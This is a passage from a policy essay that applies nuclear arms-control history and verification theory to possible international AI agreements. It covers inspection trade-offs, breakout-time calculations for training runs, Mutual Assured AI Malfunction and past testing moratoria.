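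Soviet leaders objected to having inspectors at all. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its earlier offer of three visits, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The suspicion had some basis, since the Eisenhower administration had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". America's military chiefs wanted to keep testing to maintain nuclear superiority, so better seismometers might not have persuaded them to accept a test ban.

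### Too little access or too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a general theory from this kind of dispute. Arms are expensive, so two rivals should often be able to save money by agreeing to build fewer. A state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare. Another obstacle is that inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn about everything nearby.

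In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. An agreement has to meet two conditions. Inspectors must have a good enough chance of catching a violation to make cheating unattractive. They must also not learn so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or to build up its own forces than keep the agreement. The first condition sets a minimum level of access and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

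An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation. The inspected state gains 40 if it cheats successfully and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. It stays honest when:

40 × (1 − t) ≤ 20 × t, so t must be at least 67%

The monitoring state gets 25 from keeping the agreement. Exploiting what its inspectors learn would bring it 50 × *t*, because inspectors with more access also learn more. It keeps the agreement when:

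50 × t ≤ 25, so t can be at most 50%

| Chance of catching a violation | Expected gain from cheating | Gain from exploiting secrets (against 25 for keeping the deal) | Who breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 | 20 | Inspected state |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | Inspected state |
| 60% | 4 | 30 | Both |
| 70% | −2 | 35 | Monitoring state |

Making inspections reveal less can solve this problem, but adding more inspections cannot. If exploiting the secrets brought only 30 × *t*, the maximum would rise to 83 percent, and any level of access between 67 and 83 percent would work. Reducing the gain from cheating also helps. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred.

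In the model, two rivals could always reach an agreement if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, cheating would bring the same response, just as quickly, as if there had never been an agreement. Neither side would lose by trying an agreement, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

That result depends on arms being a pure expense. Training a frontier model also costs money, but the developer expects to earn it back, so an AI agreement might save the two sides nothing, and its benefit would then have to come from the danger it averted. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge a related gap in their model. They suggest that the great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check between the world wars by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the model leaves out the cost to the economy.

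### Evidence from three arms races

The theory fits the history of the INF Treaty well. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms at their own most sensitive plants. In the second round of talks they asked for access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

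Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because it did not want anyone to see the "bareness of the cupboard". Discovering Britain's military weakness would have alarmed France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack.

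In the most troubling case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI treaty that made refusing access a violation could lead to the same mistake, unless it also let a state offer other evidence of compliance.

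Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety, so the cases do not show how often secrecy is the main obstacle. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure includes all spending in those races, whatever its cause.

### Where AI falls on two scales

Some technologies make these conditions harder to meet than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe treat the two obstacles mentioned earlier as scales. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology,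 and higher integration means that each inspection exposes more secrets.

| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with varied monitoring | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: no agreements |

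To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24 technologies and counted 29 episodes, because some technologies changed position on the scales over time. For each episode, they checked whether governments had reached an agreement, what monitoring it included, and whether negotiators had struggled with the predicted problems. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral.

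The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 illustrate the worst combination, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so Soviet negotiators often asked that the American Space Shuttle count as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that any inspection able to settle such questions would disclose information that might "create an unacceptable risk".

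Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They recommend rules about what states do with AI, even though violations might be discovered only after they cause harm. But they rated the technologies and judged the results themselves, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone, including motor vehicles, for which they record no serious attempt at a limit. They also left out technologies, such as electricity, that merely improve weapons. General-purpose AI is more like electricity than a drone, so their prediction extends the theory beyond the technologies they tested.

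The prediction is most convincing for a treaty that bans only military AI. Under a cap on all training runs above a certain size, inspectors would only need to tell large runs from small ones, which is easier than telling military models from civilian ones. Like the hypothetical ban on motor vehicles, the cap would sacrifice the civilian value of what it forbids. Integration would remain a problem, because a data centre that trains a large model may also hold trade secrets, customers' files and military work.

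### Making military AI easier to recognise

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) builds on the same framework but is more optimistic. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, argues that governments can make military and civilian uses easier to tell apart. The INF Treaty succeeded partly because each side could identify the other's missiles and the rule covered a narrow class of them. Hickey would similarly limit weapon platforms, which outsiders can recognise more easily than the models inside them. Governments could also use specialised military models that differ from commercial ones, or forbid particular abilities, such as self-replication.

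To check these rules, Hickey suggests a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Governments would test one another's models, starting among allies. Hickey concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner could easily change the software.

The approach seems promising for drones and missiles but much less so for cyberattacks, because attackers can use commercial AI tools instead of military ones. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's commercial programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. About four of the intrusions succeeded, according to Dodge and Hochberg.

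Vaynman and Volpe themselves proposed a way out of the dead zone in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would require military AI to carry recognisable marks, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. A cartel could discipline its members' suppliers, but a government planning a secret attack would have a strong reason to leave the mark off.

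### How better monitoring reveals more

Nuclear inspectors could check compliance without seeing most of the valuable research behind a weapon, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that AI inspectors may need some access to source code, chips or models. Daley considers a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China declare all large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. He finds that more detailed records reassure the other side but expose more secrets. Hiding some of the detail leaves doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more access.

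If the operator of the 16,000-chip site described earlier reported chip use every hour, a rival could work out when a large run began and perhaps when to expect a new model. Reporting only monthly totals would make the schedule harder to work out, but it would also make violations harder to detect. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the site about 43 hours, or 6 percent of its monthly capacity. The operator could hide that much by exaggerating the site's other work.

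This trade-off remains even with better analysis. An AI system good at spotting forbidden runs in the records would probably also reveal more about the permitted ones. Records that looked harmless when the parties signed might reveal a company's research strategy five years later, so the agreement should specify when the secretariat must delete them.

One proposed answer is hardware that proves compliance without disclosing the computation. A chip could keep an encrypted log of its work and produce a mathematical proof that the total stayed below the limit. The other side could check the proof without seeing the log. In the numerical example, this would make each inspection less revealing, much as the INF sensor did, and so raise the maximum.

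But such a proof would not cover undeclared chips, and both governments would have to trust the chip that produced it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept an American-designed meter unless their own engineers could examine it, which could expose trade secrets. A joint secretariat faces the same problem of trust, as the CIA's infiltration of the Iraq inspections showed.

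### The Baruch Plan and the problem of going first

Even with perfect monitoring, two governments could want different agreements. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, would have given up its weapons only once international control was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and forgo a bomb of its own while its rival kept an arsenal. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. The Soviet Union proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs first.

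Scholars disagree about how much this inequality mattered. Among the works Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues stress it, while Zaidi and Dafoe point to growing Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A cap on AI at today's level would raise the same objection. American companies would keep their lead, their unreleased models and what they learned from building them. Destroying the models would remove only part of this advantage, because the researchers would remember how they made them.

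The superpowers agreed to their main limits later, once each could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this shared vulnerability also made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible, because both superpowers then wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability between AI powers would mean. Some strategists hope that being able to sabotage each other's data centres could provide it.

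Two sides could reach parity with unequal numbers of weapons. The first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, but the Americans were ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. In a 1922 treaty, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, so the unequal terms held for about twelve years.

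States may also sign for different reasons. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. His example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, whose supporters pursued all three. A state leading in AI might therefore sign an agreement because it expected to stay ahead under it.

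### When a leader would sign

Suppose that whichever country builds superintelligence first gains 100 and the other loses 100, while racing carries some risk of a catastrophe that costs each of them 300. An agreement on equal terms is worth zero to both. If the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, it expects to gain 40 from a race without a catastrophe (70 − 30). With a risk *r* of catastrophe, it prefers the agreement when:

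40 × (1 − r) − 300 × r < 0, so r must exceed 12%

The follower expects to lose the race, so it prefers equal terms at any level of risk. The table also shows a deal that leaves the leader ahead, worth 20 to the leader and −20 to the follower:

| Leader's chance of winning | Terms | Leader signs if risk exceeds | Follower signs if risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Equal | 12% | 0% |
| 70% | Leader stays ahead | 6% | 0% |
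| 50% | Equal | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | Leader stays ahead | 0% | 7% |

A confident leader resists equal terms. A follower that is catching up resists unequal ones, so if the leader waits until its advantage has almost gone, the follower may reject terms it would once have welcomed. Optimism also makes agreement harder. If each country put its own chance of winning at 60 percent, both would refuse equal terms until the risk exceeded about 6 percent.

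The example assumes that winning is worth a great deal. Daley makes the same point about his proposed warning system. A leader that expected a small lead to fade might accept monitoring to avoid surprises, but one that expected a lasting and decisive advantage would not, because monitoring would give its rival time to respond. AI leads have been short so far, which would favour an agreement, but AI that speeds up its own development could turn a lead of months into one that is much harder to close.

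### American and Chinese positions

In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg made the bluntest American case against signing. They argue that China wants AI arms control partly because it expects to cheat, knowing that American courts would enforce the treaty on American companies while the Communist Party ignored it at home. They also argue that China is behind in foundation models and hardware, so it would gain from slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor compliance record, and conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can.

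The point about courts is sound, because an open society does find it harder to cheat. Coe and Vaynman found that this worried American officials during the Cold War, but the officials responded by asking for more inspections. Good enough monitoring would make trust unnecessary. Dodge and Hochberg overstate their case when they say that AI cannot be inspected, given the evidence on counting chips and checking what the chips compute. Their argument about the American lead is stronger, though it assumes that the danger comes mainly from China. A leading country that also feared losing control of its own systems would have something to gain from a joint limit. Amodei wants verified restraint for roughly that reason.

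Chinese officials have called for international cooperation on AI, including technology sharing. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as a bid to write the rules. In early 2026 China's position was that the United States and Russia should cut their nuclear arsenals first. If Beijing took the same view of AI, it would expect the United States to give up some of its advantage before China accepted a limit. The Chinese researchers who worked with American colleagues on verification in 2026 have been more open, but they do not speak for their government.

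The table suggests an explanation for why being behind could lead China to refuse nuclear limits but welcome AI limits. China can steadily close the nuclear gap by building more missiles, and a freeze would prevent that. If it expected the AI gap to widen, even an unequal limit could be better for it than racing.

### Dividing up a limit

Even when both sides want an agreement, each still wants the best terms for itself. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this tension back to Thomas Schelling. According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States had AI chips equivalent to roughly 14 million H100s at the end of 2025, and China had about 2 million. Neither a freeze nor an equal cap is likely to be accepted. A freeze would preserve the US lead of seven to one. An equal cap of 5 million would let China more than double its stock, while the United States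 would have to switch off more than 9 million, worth about $235 billion at $25,000 each.

An equal limit on the size of each training run would be easier for both countries to accept, because it would stop their most ambitious projects without forcing either to scrap chips. The United States could still run more experiments and serve more customers than China, so China might ask for additional concessions.

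Washington could offer to relax some export controls in stages as China opened data centres to inspection, with each sale of chips following a successful inspection. This could avoid Baruch's mistake. Dodge and Hochberg would object that it gives away America's best leverage, but if China stopped cooperating, the United States would have lost control of one shipment and could cancel the next. China could close the remaining sites if the United States stopped selling, although it could not take back what the inspectors had already learned.

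## Warning time and the response to a breach

If two governments agree on terms and one later decides to cheat, the other has to notice the breach, confirm it, choose a response and carry it out within the cheating side's breakout time, which is the time it needs to reach the forbidden level. If inspectors find a secret training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning".

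### Significant quantities and detection deadlines

The IAEA plans its inspections around how much material a state would need for a bomb and how fast the state could use that material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 percent or more). For less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

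The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components. The last column below gives its traditional goals for detecting a diversion:

| Material | Time to make components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
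| Uranium below 20 percent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume that the state has already built the plants it needs, tested the process and made the bomb's other parts. They leave out the time to move the material and assemble the weapon.

Under older IAEA guidance, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes, detection time should roughly match conversion time, but for metal it doesn't. If inspectors come every 30 days and conversion takes 10, a state that removes the metal just after a visit will have its components ready 20 days before the next one. If it removed the metal on a random day, it would still finish before the next visit two times in three. Cameras and seals narrow the gap, and the agency now plans its inspections country by country, but some materials can be made into a bomb too quickly for monthly visits to give reliable warning.

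### Iran's breakout time

Negotiators can also lengthen the breakout time, as Iran and six world powers did in 2015. In that agreement, breakout time meant the time needed to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. It can be roughly estimated using the separative work units introduced earlier.

Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 comes in 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent uranium. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and several tonnes of uranium already enriched to around 4 percent. The deal allowed 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type for enriching uranium, and enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent. It also limited the stock to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, so Iran shipped most of what it had to Russia. If each centrifuge does about 0.9 units of work a year:

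before the deal: 27.8 × 50 = 1,390 units, at 9,000 a year = 8 weeks

under the deal: (27.8 × 194) − 940 = 4,450 units, at 4,550 a year = 51 weeks

The 940 units are the work already done on the stock Iran could keep. These results are close to the official estimates of two to three months before the deal and about a year under it. Most of the increase came from the limit on the stock. If Iran had reduced its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept its old stock, it would have needed only about 16 weeks.

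The United States left the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. By the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to IAEA figures reported by PBS. That contains 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Starting with uranium at 60 percent, even the 5,060 old centrifuges could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about nine days, not counting the time to reconnect them.

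The bombing damaged the plants but left inspectors unable to account for the uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, then let inspectors back only into undamaged sites, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In October 2025, Iran cancelled its inspection agreement after United Nations sanctions returned, JNS reports.

A second war followed in February 2026. That June, Washington and Tehran signed an interim agreement that calls for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspections would have to wait for a final agreement and practical steps to end sanctions. Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* that former officials warned that verifying the stock after such a gap would be hard work.

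The 2015 limits created the warning time their designers wanted, but a year's warning is of little use when the party meant to respond has already left the agreement.

### A breakout formula for AI

The corresponding calculation for a training limit is:

time = operations required ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second)

At the practical speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips reach 10²⁶ FLOP in:

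10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds = 29 days

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16,000 | 43 hours | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

To give a year's warning of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, as the Iran deal did for a bomb, an agreement would have to keep each side from using more than about 7,900 chips in secret. This seems achievable, since inspectors can look for large sites. But a government that breaks the agreement openly can also use the chips inspectors know about, and the two leading countries have millions of them. An AI agreement that leaves civilian chips running therefore gives much less warning of an open breach than of a secret one.

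Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their MIRI draft treaty instead lets the chips stay, under monitoring, so that people can go on using existing AI.

A possible compromise is a chip that stops working unless its electronic licence is regularly renewed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), proposes such licences to discourage smuggling and separately suggests joint off-switches to let states enforce limits together. If a joint body had to renew every licence weekly, a government that seized 100,000 chips could complete at most about a quarter of a training run of 10²⁶ operations before the chips shut down. However, a determined government would try to bypass the licence check, and Hendrycks and colleagues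 don't expect such features to be perfectly secure.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation treats the number of operations as fixed, but better algorithms reduce it. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a cheat with 1,000 chips would finish sooner by waiting than by starting an eight-year run at once. It could wait two years, train in under 11 months and finish in less than three years in total. With a tenfold yearly gain, it could finish in under two years.

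Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another gain of that size would shorten the 29 days to about four.

Existing models are another shortcut, much like Iran's 60 percent uranium. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that had legally trained a model to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could reach the limit with only three more days of training on 100,000 chips. A state could also steal a stronger model trained before the agreement, and would need no training. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could keep their weights from a rival superpower without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers. They would aim instead to keep the weights from terrorists.

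The largest omission is AI that speeds up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system working together, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. They call fully autonomous AI research of this kind an "intelligence recursion". Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a threefold gain in efficiency that would otherwise take a year would take about five weeks. The tenfold figure is illustrative, and a shortage of chips for experiments might make the real speedup smaller, but a breakout time calculated at the start of such a process would soon be wrong.

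Other omissions make a breach look faster than it would be. A cheat also has to gather its chips, recover from failed training runs and do the later training that makes a model useful. Negotiators probably shouldn't count on these delays, just as the IAEA assumes that a state already has the other parts of a bomb ready.

### Consultation, sanctions, resumed development and force

Most suspected breaches will have innocent explanations, so governments usually begin by talking. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Moscow denied any breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The two governments could take six years over consultation because the radar was never finished.

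A training run allows much less time. Suppose a power meter raises an alarm on the second day of a 29-day run. If checking the records takes five days, getting inspectors in takes a week, and the governments argue over the report for two weeks, the run has one day left. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or a suspension of trade privileges. The parties could also agree that a disputed run stops while they investigate. If the run turned out to be legitimate, the developer would lose some computing time but could resume from a saved copy.

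Sanctions take longer to work than most training runs last, so their main value is as a threat. To make that threat credible, the Iran deal included a "snapback" procedure that let a participant restore United Nations sanctions without the risk of a veto in the Security Council. Sanctions returned in September 2025, more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. Part of the delay was deliberate, because European governments still hoped to revive the deal. An AI agreement could make some penalties, such as a halt to chip deliveries, take effect automatically unless governments acted to prevent them.

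The injured side can also resume its own development. This is the usual last resort in nuclear arms control, and treaties provide for it with a withdrawal clause. The NPT requires three months' notice, whereas 100,000 chips would need about one month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, so other governments had almost four years of warning and still failed to prevent the test.

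Threatening to resume is also less convincing when one side is far behind, or when both fear losing control of the technology, because carrying out the threat would mean starting a second dangerous project. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

The most extreme response to a breach is military force. In a 2023 article in *Time*, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that members of an international moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." The nuclear precedents are discouraging. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme, and the 2025 strikes on Iran caused inspectors to lose track of its uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise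 destroy the chips but leave copies of the model elsewhere, and it could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of force, or of measures short of force, already restrains the leading countries without any treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

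Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state races for superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The state could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain power over its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues also believe that large AI projects are too exposed for their owners to prevent rivals from disabling them, so a state that understands the situation should expect to fail and not try.

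*Superintelligence Strategy* does not present the standoff as self-sustaining or likely to last for decades. Governments would need to state which projects they consider threatening and how their responses would escalate, from spying to sabotage and, in the extreme case, open hostilities. They would not fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, and would build them away from cities. They would also open their projects to inspection, so that nobody attacked a site that was only running a consumer service.

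The resemblance to MAD is looser than the name suggests:

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Visibility | Radar and satellites can show missiles in flight | Rivals must judge progress inside data centres |
| Red line | A nuclear launch | Fully automated AI research, which may arrive gradually |
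| What must survive | Enough weapons to strike back | The ability to disable the project |
| Result of the response | Devastation | Delay or failure of the project |

MAD is stable when both sides' weapons can survive an attack, but MAIM requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable. If a government thinks its rival is about to hide or fortify a project, it has a reason to act while it still can, and the rival has a reason to hurry. This is close to the fear of surprise attack that Schelling and Halperin wanted arms control to remove.

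### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism concerns what rivals can detect. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 by catching radioactive particles in paper filters, but that some officials in Washington still doubted it. Superintelligence is unlikely to leave a comparable trace. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

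Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would improve visibility. MIRI finds this circular because a state needs a credible threat to force its rival to accept inspection, but without inspection it may not know when to carry out the threat. Voluntary inspection under a treaty would avoid this problem, but only if both sides wanted a treaty.

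A related difficulty is defining the red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that thousands of AI systems designing their successors without human help would clearly cross the line. They add that a threat can work without an exact boundary, noting that the United States has never specified how large a cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken the grid down.

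The example is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas outsiders may not be able to tell when human contributions stop mattering as AI takes over more of the research. MIRI also warns that automated research might move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. If those projections are wrong, they would use an earlier line instead.

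Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly slowed each other's projects but never halted them. Those games are a small sample, and a real government might be more cautious than a player.

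An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and that having its project disabled would cost it 20. The state goes ahead unless its rival has at least an 83 percent chance of success:

100 × (1 − chance) = 20 × chance, so chance = 83%

If sabotage only delayed the project, reducing the prize from 100 to 80, it would not deter the state. If the rival threatened wider hostilities that would cost the state 200, a 33 percent chance of them would be enough to deter it. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on such wider threats, which are more dangerous to make. MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up at lower odds.

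Hendrycks and Khoja quote a similar objection from researchers at RAND, an American think tank, who argue that a state might as well pursue its project because it would lose about as much by abandoning it as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would still be useful if the state went ahead, because the state would have to spend money protecting its project and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but that is a weaker claim than saying MAIM will deter rivals from racing.

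Sabotage could also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack an American project. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that a victim may not know whom to punish for a covert attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on identifying the saboteur, because its purpose is to disable a project before it succeeds. That answers the objection based on the comparison with MAD, but the sabotaged state could still retaliate, possibly against the wrong country.

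In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by acting first. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, and inspectors still could not locate its uranium. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

How much this matters depends on whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, partly because nobody could test such an attack beforehand. If he is right, states have much less reason to attack AI projects. But Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still start a war.

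MIRI would keep the threat but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. In 2024, xAI built its first site with 100,000 chips, in Memphis, in about four months. A rival that objected when construction began would have had roughly five months before a training run on those chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 29 days if it waited for training to start. But to gain that extra time, governments would have to confront one another over buildings that might only ever serve ordinary customers.

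## Restraint without a treaty

A government or a company can also hold back without signing a treaty or being threatened. Restraint is unilateral when one party holds back whatever the others do, and reciprocal when each party holds back because the others do. The best-known nuclear cases have lasted very different lengths of time. A pause in testing that began in 1958 collapsed after 34 months. The American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range weapons in 1991 have largely held for 35 years, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

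### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would hold no more if other countries also stopped. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they were already preparing. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, the day talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped.

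Each country gave up testing new warhead designs, but nobody had written down what counted as a test. From 1960, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 underground experiments in which nuclear fission released less energy than half a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower's administration decided, without consulting the Soviet Union, that these were not weapon tests.

Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from its fallout and a large underground one from its seismic waves, but they could not detect a government's preparations to resume testing. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would start again, over the objections of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The public learned of the decision at the end of August, and the first explosion was on 1 September. Over the next ten weeks the Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests, including the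 largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

The moratorium failed mainly because Soviet leaders came to want the tests more than they feared the reaction. The crisis over Berlin had made a show of strength attractive. France, an American ally that had never joined the pause, had been testing in Algeria since February 1960, which gave Soviet leaders a grievance. Eisenhower had also weakened the promise in December 1959, when he announced that the United States was free to resume testing after giving notice. A country that prepared in secret could also finish a long series of tests before the other side was ready. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

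Kennedy's conclusion was too sweeping. The five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers have all observed an informal halt to nuclear testing since 1996, and the only alleged breaches involve very small explosions. By 1996 their scientists knew their warheads well and could simulate much of what they used to test, so they had less to gain from breaking the promise.

### The withdrawals of 1991

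The pledges Bush and Gorbachev exchanged in 1991 mostly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. Bush promised to destroy roughly 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made similar promises and also promised to destroy nuclear landmines.

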